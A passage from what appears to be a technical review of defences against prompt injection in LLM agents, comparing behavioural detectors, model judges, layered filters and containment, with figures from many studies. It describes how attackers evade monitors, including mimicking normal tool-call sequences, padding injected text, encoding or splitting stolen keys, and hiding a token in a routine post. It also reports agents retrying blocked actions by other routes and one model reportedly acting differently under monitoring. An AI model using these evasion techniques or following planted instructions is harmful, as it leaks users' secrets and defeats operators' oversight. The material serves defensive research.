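| Keyword rules | 100% | 25% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Classifier on the current turn | 100% | 15% | 15% | 43 ms |
| Classifier on the last three turns | 99% | 55% | 77% | 43 ms |
| Fraud-detection layer | 90% | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The two classifiers represent the text with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and ran on a GPU. The fraud-detection layer needed only one CPU thread. Its recall is lower than the share of attacks it stopped because recall covers every partial session that eventually leads to an attack, including early turns with little to detect. Stopping an attack takes only one alarm before the harmful action.

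The precision figures depend on half of the test set being attacks. If half of the partial sessions were also attacks, 90% precision and 66% recall imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. With one attack in a thousand sessions, precision would fall to about 1%. By the same calculation, the three-turn classifier has a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, and its precision at that attack rate would be about 9%. When attacks are rare, the three-turn classifier could therefore be more useful even though it is slower and has lower recall, at least at the thresholds in this test.

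The features also match the attacks unusually closely. An interaction counts as adversarial if the agent reads a sensitive file and sends data outside, or runs something privileged without authorisation. One feature measures the gap between a sensitive read and an outside send, which is nearly the same as the first condition. A written rule about those two events might also have done well, but the keyword rules in the comparison looked only for suspicious words.

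Yu and colleagues also tested each group of features separately. The features that follow the course of the session stopped 87% of attacks, close to the 94% for all 42 features in that test. Removing the context features from the full set raised the rate from 94% to 97%. The result for the session features supports looking across turns, but the templates spread every attack over several turns, so a detector that reads one turn at a time was bound to do poorly. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the features.

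### Tests on recorded agent runs

The order of calls is less useful for detecting attacks that change what the calls contain. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks altered tool arguments, tool results or both. The paper represented each session as a graph that linked consecutive calls and calls that shared data.

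A detector given only the tool names, the length of each result and a hash of the arguments had an AUROC of 0.640. Adding the text of the arguments and results raised it to 0.917. A simpler XGBoost model, which did not use the links between calls, reached 0.975, with 93% recall and a 7% false-positive rate. On ATBench, a second benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784.

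The detector did worst on attacks that altered only the arguments, which are the most like the running example. In one test run, it caught 37% of these 57 attacks, compared with 87% of those that altered both arguments and results. Argument-only attacks can replace one file path or identifier with another, which hardly changes the text.

Zavrak also found that a common way of splitting the data makes detectors look better than they are. A detector without access to the text had an AUROC of 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but only 0.640 when the test tasks were new. It had apparently learned which tools belonged to which task. All the attacks used one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so detectors that read text may have partly recognised that model's style, even on new tasks.

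Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on one collection of runs can do badly on another. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test AgentShield. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. When they trained the same designs on AgentDojo, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.996.

The highest scores were weak evidence that a detector could recognize hijacking. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and in none of the harmless runs, so a search for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, even the text "2026" helped separate harmless runs from attacks, because the generator used different templates for each.

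Precision fell here too when attacks were rare. If 2% of runs were attacks, the logistic regression would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the other runs were plainly harmless, but 3.9% if they were harmless but resembled attacks. An operator whose agents do a lot of unusual but legitimate work should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

### A second model as judge

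A language model can judge whether an action serves the user's request without learning what is normal for a particular agent. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a toolkit that includes such a check, called AlignmentCheck. It gives a model the original request and a record of what the agent has done, and the model judges whether the newest step serves some aim other than the user's. In the running example, the user asked for a summary and did not ask the agent to post anything, so there is good reason to flag the post.

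Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on both collections of runs with two models. It was the only detector in their study that worked on AgentDojo without being trained on it.

| Model used as judge | Runs | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
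| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms than Llama on AgentDojo but more on AgentDrift, so a better model isn't necessarily a better judge for every kind of work. The AgentDojo results may be optimistic because Meta, which released the prompt, had evaluated it on that benchmark.

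In these tests, the judge read the tool names and arguments but not the results of the calls. Instructions on a web page therefore couldn't reach it directly, although a hijacked agent might copy some of them into an argument. But if a user asks the agent to follow the steps on a page, a judge that can't read the page can't tell whether an action is one of those steps. Qu and colleagues note that such checks remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks because the checker is itself a language model.

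Using a model as a judge also takes time. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) argues that the delay makes such checks practical for conversational turns but not for every tool call. An operator can reduce the delay by using the judge only when faster checks are inconclusive, as Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) do in *Agent-Sentry*.

One system records where each argument in a tool call came from, such as the user's prompt, a trusted tool or an untrusted page. An XGBoost classifier uses 17 features of this record and of the sequence of calls to allow the action, block it or pass it on for further checks. The system then checks values such as recipients and account numbers against an allow-list, and a language model decides the remaining cases. On 5,380 runs collected by its developers, the system blocked 96.8% of successful attacks, allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and sent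 3.1% of decisions to the language model. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, it blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

A version that used handwritten patterns instead of the classifier blocked nearly as many attacks (95.3%) but allowed only 89.3% of harmless runs. It also sent 31% of decisions to the judge. Both versions rely partly on the agent to report where its arguments came from. A hijacked agent could report this incorrectly, so the system checks some of the reports against the text of earlier results.

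*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports that companies already use commercial platforms in production to record agents' tool calls and intervene in anomalous behaviour, with some platforms covering thousands of agents. The account is second-hand and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is evidence that companies use such monitoring but not that it works.

### Mimicry

An attacker can try to avoid a behavioural detector by using only steps that the agent commonly takes. Security researchers call this mimicry and studied it long before LLM agents existed.

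In 1996, Forrest and colleagues showed that short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, could describe a Unix program's normal behaviour. An exploited program tended to produce sequences that did not appear in its normal runs. In 2002, Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker could evade a detector based on these sequences by inserting harmless system calls between the ones the attack needs, until every short sequence matches one from normal runs.

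The same thing can happen in the worked example, where posting straight after reading the credential file added 5.6 bits. If the agent instead goes back to fetching, which follows such a read half the time, then saves a note and posts, the run scores 1.0 + 6.6 + 1.0 + 1.3 + 0.7 = 10.7 bits. This is below the threshold of 13, even though the run has more steps than before. A written rule would still block the post, because its flag stays set however many steps come in between.

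Checking longer sequences of calls makes mimicry harder. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, a detector that examines each new call together with the three before it. Praetor permits only sequences that appeared in earlier harmless runs, and also checks whether the arguments resemble earlier ones. In three scenarios with fixed workflows, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for Aegis, which checks each call separately. Praetor added 2.2 milliseconds per call and caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail.

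Across all five scenarios, attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time. If both figures are simple averages, the rate in the other two scenarios was about 11%. Praetor suits agents that do one narrow job with a few tools, and Dang expects more failed tasks when an agent's work is more varied. Praetor's training runs must be free of attacks, and Dang did not test what happens if an attacker tampers with them.

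Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors, and only Dang's included adaptive attackers. In it, an algorithm spliced together 1,000 data-stealing sequences of tool calls. Only 14 (1.4%) followed a permitted order, and the argument checks stopped all 14. With so few cases, the argument checks could still miss up to 23% of such attacks. The 1.4% also applies only to sequences this algorithm produced. An attacker who has watched the agent needs only one sequence in a permitted order and can start from it.

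Praetor checks arguments by comparing the meaning of text, and attacks that substituted synonyms evaded these checks 18% of the time. Dang concludes that sensitive arguments need a final check against exact lists of permitted values.

Attackers may also control a feature that a detector uses without changing the agent's actions. The detectors trained on AgentDrift relied heavily on the length of tool results, and an attacker writes part of those results. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the logistic regression and from 68% to zero for the neural network. They edited recorded runs, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would still have followed the longer instructions.

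Mimicry doesn't defeat every detector. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) tested a system that uses a language model to look for intrusions in computer logs. After 4,000 fake events were added, the system still found 14 of the 15 malicious items it had found before, and it raised three new false alarms. But the test used an existing mimicry method, and an attacker who designed fake events for this system might have done better.

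### Why one ordinary post is enough

An attacker who has to mimic the agent's usual behaviour to avoid detection can't delete a server if the agent never does, or run programs the agent doesn't use. Limits on rate and volume also help. If an agent normally makes ten posts a day of 2 kilobytes each, an attacker who keeps to that pattern can take at most 20 kilobytes a day. Stealing a 1-gigabyte database would then take about 137 years.

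Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise two pages and post the result to a public forum, a task it often does. One page contains a planted instruction to include a 40-character API token, which is short enough to fit in one post. The agent fetches both pages, saves a note and posts the summary with the token at the end. The sequence model gives this run a score of 3.1 bits, the same as a harmless run, because both have the same sequence of tool calls. The call rate is also normal, the post is only 2% longer than usual, the agent has posted to the forum before, and the user asked for the post.

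Only the argument differs, so the detector has to read it. A secret scanner may recognise the plain token, but the attacker can ask the agent to encode it. A judge that reads the argument may flag an unexplained string at the end of a summary, but it is less likely to detect a token that the agent hides in the wording.

Records of where each argument came from aren't enough to identify an abnormal call either, because even in a harmless run the text of the post comes from an untrusted page. Sequeira and colleagues leave message bodies and web addresses off their allow-list because these change with every call, so an undecided call to a posting tool goes to the language model for a decision. They acknowledge that the model may miss an attacker's value inside content that otherwise looks legitimate, such as a realistic invoice with a false account number.

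A single call can carry more than one secret. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious tools whose names and descriptions lead an agent to pass them its context as arguments.

A behavioural detector is more likely to catch an attack that requires the agent to do something unusual. If the user asked only for a summary, the post itself is out of place, and a judge can flag it without recognising the token. If the agent normally posts only to a private site, the attacker can't read an ordinary post and has to make the agent send the token to a new address, which a detector can notice.

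## Testing against adaptive attackers and combining the checks

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks written before the test began. A real attacker can see an attack fail, change it and try again. How far a published rate applies to that attacker depends on what they know and how many times they can try.

### Four grades of attacker

| Grade | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
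| Unaware | Reuses attacks written without this detector in mind |
| Knows the design | Has read how the detector works and writes the attack around it |
| Can query | Submits attacks and learns whether each one worked |
| Can optimise | Runs an automatic search over many attempts, often guided by the detector's scores or internals |

PIGuard, a small classifier trained to recognise planted instructions, performs very differently against fixed and adaptive attacks. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, it stopped all of a benchmark's fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) then had a language model rewrite the attacks, telling it only how often each version had succeeded, and the success rate rose to 28.0%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also gave its search program the detector's verdict and confidence score, and reached a success rate of 71%.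 The two studies used different setups, so the extra information may not account for the whole difference.

Knowing how a defense works helps an attacker separately from having access to it. Nasr and colleagues also attacked MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. Their search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design and code.

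Operators can do little to stop attackers from querying their defenses. Anyone can download an open-source detector and test attacks on it in private. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants a payment instruction can count the payments that arrive.

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not study how far that requirement could be reduced, so the result doesn't show that an attacker with ordinary resources would do as well. They still recommend detectors as a limited layer against unsophisticated attacks.

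### What a fair test needs

Recall on a fixed set of attacks is an average, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. A detector that catches 99 of 100 attacks has 99% recall. An attacker who finds the one it misses will send only that one, so the detector's recall against that attacker is zero.

A detector can also score well on a fixed set of attacks by learning the habits of whoever wrote them, such as the five stock phrases that Abbasi and colleagues found in nearly all successful AgentDojo attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with Qwen3-4B, compared with 41.8% for the strongest attack that could be revised after each failure. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose by 11.5 percentage points.

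A fairer test holds back whole families of attack so that the developers can't tune the detector to them. Rahman and Kim's normalising guard stopped every encoding it was built for but missed the one new encoding that the model used, so it would have looked perfect without such a test. Han attacked 15 pairings of agent program and model with three versions of one attack, and only one pairing stopped all three.

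The test report should also state how many attempts the attacker had and whether those attempts could have worked. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training models to resist planted instructions, reports a failed run by an automatic attack program that got no signal about which of its attempts were better. The paper rightly does not count this failure as evidence of robustness, since a search without feedback is little more than guessing.

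Developers have to run harmless traffic through the detector at the same threshold they use for attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks read like routine office notices, so the detectors could have caught them only by flagging far more harmless text. A developer who lowers the threshold for the attack test and raises it for the false-alarm test will report good results on both, but an operator can't get both results at a single threshold.

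The last requirement is to measure the harm done. An attack that gets past a detector does no damage if the model then ignores it, and a harmless-looking reply is weak evidence that an attack failed. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, recorded the requests that reached the attacker's server. In 95% of successful attacks, the reply to the user gave no sign of the theft, so a test based only on replies would have counted those attacks as safe.

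### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A detector that stops nine attempts in ten will probably miss at least one from an attacker who tries 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

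Real attempts are seldom independent. A pattern-matching scanner gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so sending that text 20 times is no better than sending it once. But when Han sent language models the same context repeatedly, they sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so an attacker can gain by repeating an attack word for word. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because p rises over successive attempts.

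The formula can also understate the defender's chances. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 (since superseded) in coding tasks.

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

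The gap probably arises because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Once attacks on the easy tasks have succeeded, most further attempts go into the hard ones. Success at 100 attempts has to be measured, because neither the single-attempt rate nor the formula gives it.

Rahman and Kim calculated a similar curve for five wordings of one attack on GPT-4o. An attacker who tries one wording at random succeeds 52% of the time, rising to 82% with two wordings and 96% with three. If the attempts were independent, two would succeed 77% of the time and three 89%. The measured curve is steeper because the attacker never repeats a wording and has only five to choose from. The curve covers attacks on the model without a detector. Rahman and Kim's page detector flagged every reworded page in their tests. To get past it, an attacker would need a wording that both avoids detection and works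 on the model, and the curve doesn't show how many tries that would take.

Rahman and Kim tried thirteen new cover stories for the leak, and all of them failed, in 130 trials in total. When they put four similar ideas into a page that already worked, the secret leaked in 10 of 40 trials. The number of attempts allowed in a test therefore means little unless readers also know whether the attacker starts with a working example.

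Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect the attacker. In the first example, 18 of the 20 attempts raise an alarm on average. If the operator blocks the attacker at the first alarm, the chance of success falls back to about 10%. But the operator has to notice that alarm among the false ones and recognise the attacker's next attempt when it comes from a different page. If the attacker rehearses on a private copy of the detector, the operator sees no alarms from those attempts.

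### Two detectors together

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. The chance that both miss the same attack is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second check misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so the pair misses 1% overall. If every attack that gets past one check also gets past the other, the pair misses 10%, the same as either check alone.

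False alarms add up in both cases, unless the detectors also flag the same harmless calls. The table uses the earlier example of a million calls a day with 10 leaks. It assumes that each detector has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and that their false alarms are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Leaks caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Alarm if either flags, unrelated misses | 9.9 | about 2,000 |
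| Alarm if either flags, shared blind spot | 9 | about 2,000 |
| Alarm only if both flag, unrelated misses | 8.1 | about 1 |

Even in the better case, the second detector catches roughly one more leak a day and adds another thousand false alarms. Requiring both detectors to agree looks much better, since about eight in nine alarms would be real. But that estimate assumes the detectors make different mistakes, and both may mistake a commit hash for a key. An attacker would also need to fool only one detector to avoid an alarm.

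Even if two detectors' misses are unrelated on a test set, combining the detectors offers limited protection against an attacker who can choose attacks and will look for the 1% that both miss. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, even when they combined several. Three of the four detectors were small classifiers of the same type, trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so they were likely to miss the same attacks.

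Two checks work better together when they use different evidence. An attacker can hide a token from a secret scanner by encoding it, but a check on the destination address could still catch the leak. An attacker who copies an agent's usual sequence of calls may evade a behavioural detector, but a secret scanner could still find a token sent in plain text. The checks still need to be tested together, because one can interfere with the other, as the extra layer did in the canary documents.

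### Measuring each layer

A single attack success rate doesn't tell an operator which layer to improve. If an attack fails, the model may have refused it, or the model may have obeyed and the surrounding software may have blocked the result. Han therefore sorted each run by the layer that decided it. The 900 runs described at the start split into two factors:

27.0% = 36.1% × 74.8%

The model complied fully in 36.1% of runs, and the software let 74.8% of those through. The second figure is a conditional rate, like the second factor in the formula for two detectors. An operator could not simply multiply the model's compliance rate by the share of other attacks that the software lets through, because the attacks that persuade a model may be the ones its software handles badly.

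Separating the factors can show which one stopped an attack. When Han used one version of the attack on the agent program OpenClaw running kimi-k2.7-code, none of the 20 runs succeeded. The model never refused outright, and OpenClaw's controls blocked its actions. When the same model ran under Claude Code, the attack succeeded every time. An operator who credited the model for the first result and moved it to another agent program would have lost the only layer of protection that worked.

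Han's recordings of the traffic also show why the software blocked so little. After a refusal, the model often tried another way to do the same thing, such as writing a file through the terminal when the file tool had refused. So the agent can make repeated attempts without the attacker's help. A test that stops at the first blocked call would count those runs as successes for the defence.

Han then varied the labels that tell a model where content came from. The test used one pairing, chosen because labels seemed to matter most there, with 20 runs per condition. Replacing a warning on messages from other agents with neutral wording raised attack success from zero to 60%. Adding a warning to tool content cut attack success from 95% to zero. A saved memory of an earlier successful attack raised it from zero to 35%, and a warning on memory entries brought it back to zero.

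These effects are large, but all were measured against a fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues tested a related defence, Spotlighting, which uses special markers to help the model keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but their adaptive search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

To sort the runs, Han had an LLM agent judge each one twice, and people settled the 94 runs on which the two judgments differed or the agent could not decide. An operator can use the same approach on a stack of detectors by letting every check record a verdict, even when an earlier one has blocked the call. Otherwise, the operator can't tell from the log which attacks a later check would have caught, and so can't find weaknesses that the checks share.

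### Prompts, filters and network rules

Lan and colleagues compared defences at different layers on a task like the running example, in which a web page contains an instruction to send a key from the agent's context to an outside server. They ran the agent on a small model, qwen2.5:7b, 30 times for each defence.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
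| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Destination allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on URLs | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter on URL parameters | 0% | 0% |

Instructions to the model helped a little. The tags had no effect, although Han's labels did have one on a newer and larger model. With 30 runs each, the difference between 66.7% and 56.7% could easily be chance. The allow-list has the strongest result of the other four, because the agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs and the list blocked it every time.

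The zeros for the two content filters mean much less, because the keyword filter blocked only seven attempts and the entropy filter had none to block. Attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with the keyword filter and to zero with the entropy filter. Yet both filters inspect a call after the model has written it, so neither should affect how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking parameters when monitoring is active, but they describe no message that would have told it about the monitoring.

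The choice of key may also matter. The paper's example key, "SECRET_API_KEY_12345", contains two of the keyword filter's search terms. Its entropy is about 3.8 bits per character, below the entropy filter's threshold of 4. If the tests used this key, the keyword filter had an unusually easy target and the entropy filter would have missed a plain copy. With a real, random key, the keyword filter could well miss the copy and the entropy filter catch it. The address filter also had an advantage, because it blocks any path containing the word "collect" and the paper's example attacks send their data to a path of that name.

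In a larger set of 480 runs without defences, Lan and colleagues also had the agent split the key into four pieces and send them separately, which hides it from a scanner that reads one request at a time. But the longer instructions were harder to follow, and the share of runs in which anything reached the attacker fell from 99% to 77%. Evading a check can therefore make an attack less reliable, at least with a small model, even when the check catches nothing.

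All the attacks were simple and fixed, which puts the study in the lowest grade. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might get past the filters or take over a site on the allow-list. In their 120 control runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, but those runs don't show how many legitimate requests each defence would have blocked.

### Containment instead of detection

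Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Defense* that operators should contain attacks instead of trying to recognise them. A detector has to recognise every present and future way of hiding an instruction, because it lets through whatever it misses. Containment treats all outside content as hostile and limits what it can cause. If no instruction from that content can trigger a dangerous action, it doesn't matter how the instruction is worded or hidden.

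Their system deals with instructions hidden in images, such as the logo in an email signature, which become readable when one of the agent's tools decodes them. It works in three steps:

1. When a decoding tool returns a result, the integration layer labels the result untrusted and signs the label, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. The layer keeps its own record of which untrusted results have entered each agent's context, including through messages from other agents.
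3. When an agent calls a critical tool, such as one that sends email, the layer checks that record and blocks the call if anything untrusted could have influenced it.

Of 24 hidden instructions, all succeeded without a defence, 62.5% succeeded against a keyword scanner or a scanner based on regular expressions, and none succeeded against the new system. A simpler system that labelled data without signatures also stopped them all. The scanners were weak baselines that missed five of the eight disguises, including zero-width characters, look-alike letters and Base64. A scanner that cleaned and decoded text first would probably have caught those three, reducing the attack's success rate to 25%.

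The 24 instructions were a fixed set of disguises, and a system that ignores the text was bound to do equally well on all of them. In a more demanding test, the attacker already controlled an agent and had it present a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated tool. The system still blocked the call because it relied on its own record. When Yocam and colleagues switched that record off, the same attack succeeded.

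Containment can also fail when the system's list of tools is wrong. When the researchers left one decoding tool off the list, the attack succeeded, and when they listed a harmless tool by mistake, the system blocked legitimate work. The record also misses anything that travels outside the integration layer. These gaps are easier to close than a detector's because an operator can list every tool an agent has, but not every way to phrase an instruction.

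Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested containment systems mostly on fixed attacks, the same method that made detectors look strong. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules about what the agent may do, on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed with knowledge of Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed attacks, so it was a weak test. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that Progent can resist adaptive attacks. Of five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent remained effective when the attacks adapted.

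### Tasks that need open destinations

The main objection to containment is that useful agents often have to write to addresses nobody listed beforehand and act on what they read. A strict rule against untrusted influence would stop even the agent in the running example from posting its summary.

Yocam and colleagues met this problem in one of their three legitimate tasks, paying an invoice whose number the agent had read from an image. The system blocked the payment until someone authorised that particular number. All three tasks then succeeded, but three tasks are too few to show how often a working agent would need such approvals. In a larger test reported by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data and tracks where each value came from, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The benchmark's tasks are fairly well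 defined, so the drop in completion may be larger for open-ended work.

Attacks also succeed most often on such work. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups by how much the user had specified. In the first, the user names the action and all its details. In the second, the user names the action but leaves the details to a document. In the third, the user asks the agent to do whatever the document says. Attacks were much more successful in the third group. A containment system also has the least information there, because the user hasn't specified which actions are legitimate.

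The objection limits the case for containment but doesn't refute it. An open destination is dangerous mainly when the same agent reads untrusted text and holds something worth stealing, and operators can often separate those two roles in the ways described earlier. Detection is then needed only for tasks that can't be split this way. Negotiating prices by email is one such task, because the agent has to read strangers' messages, know the company's confidential limits and write to addresses it hasn't used before.
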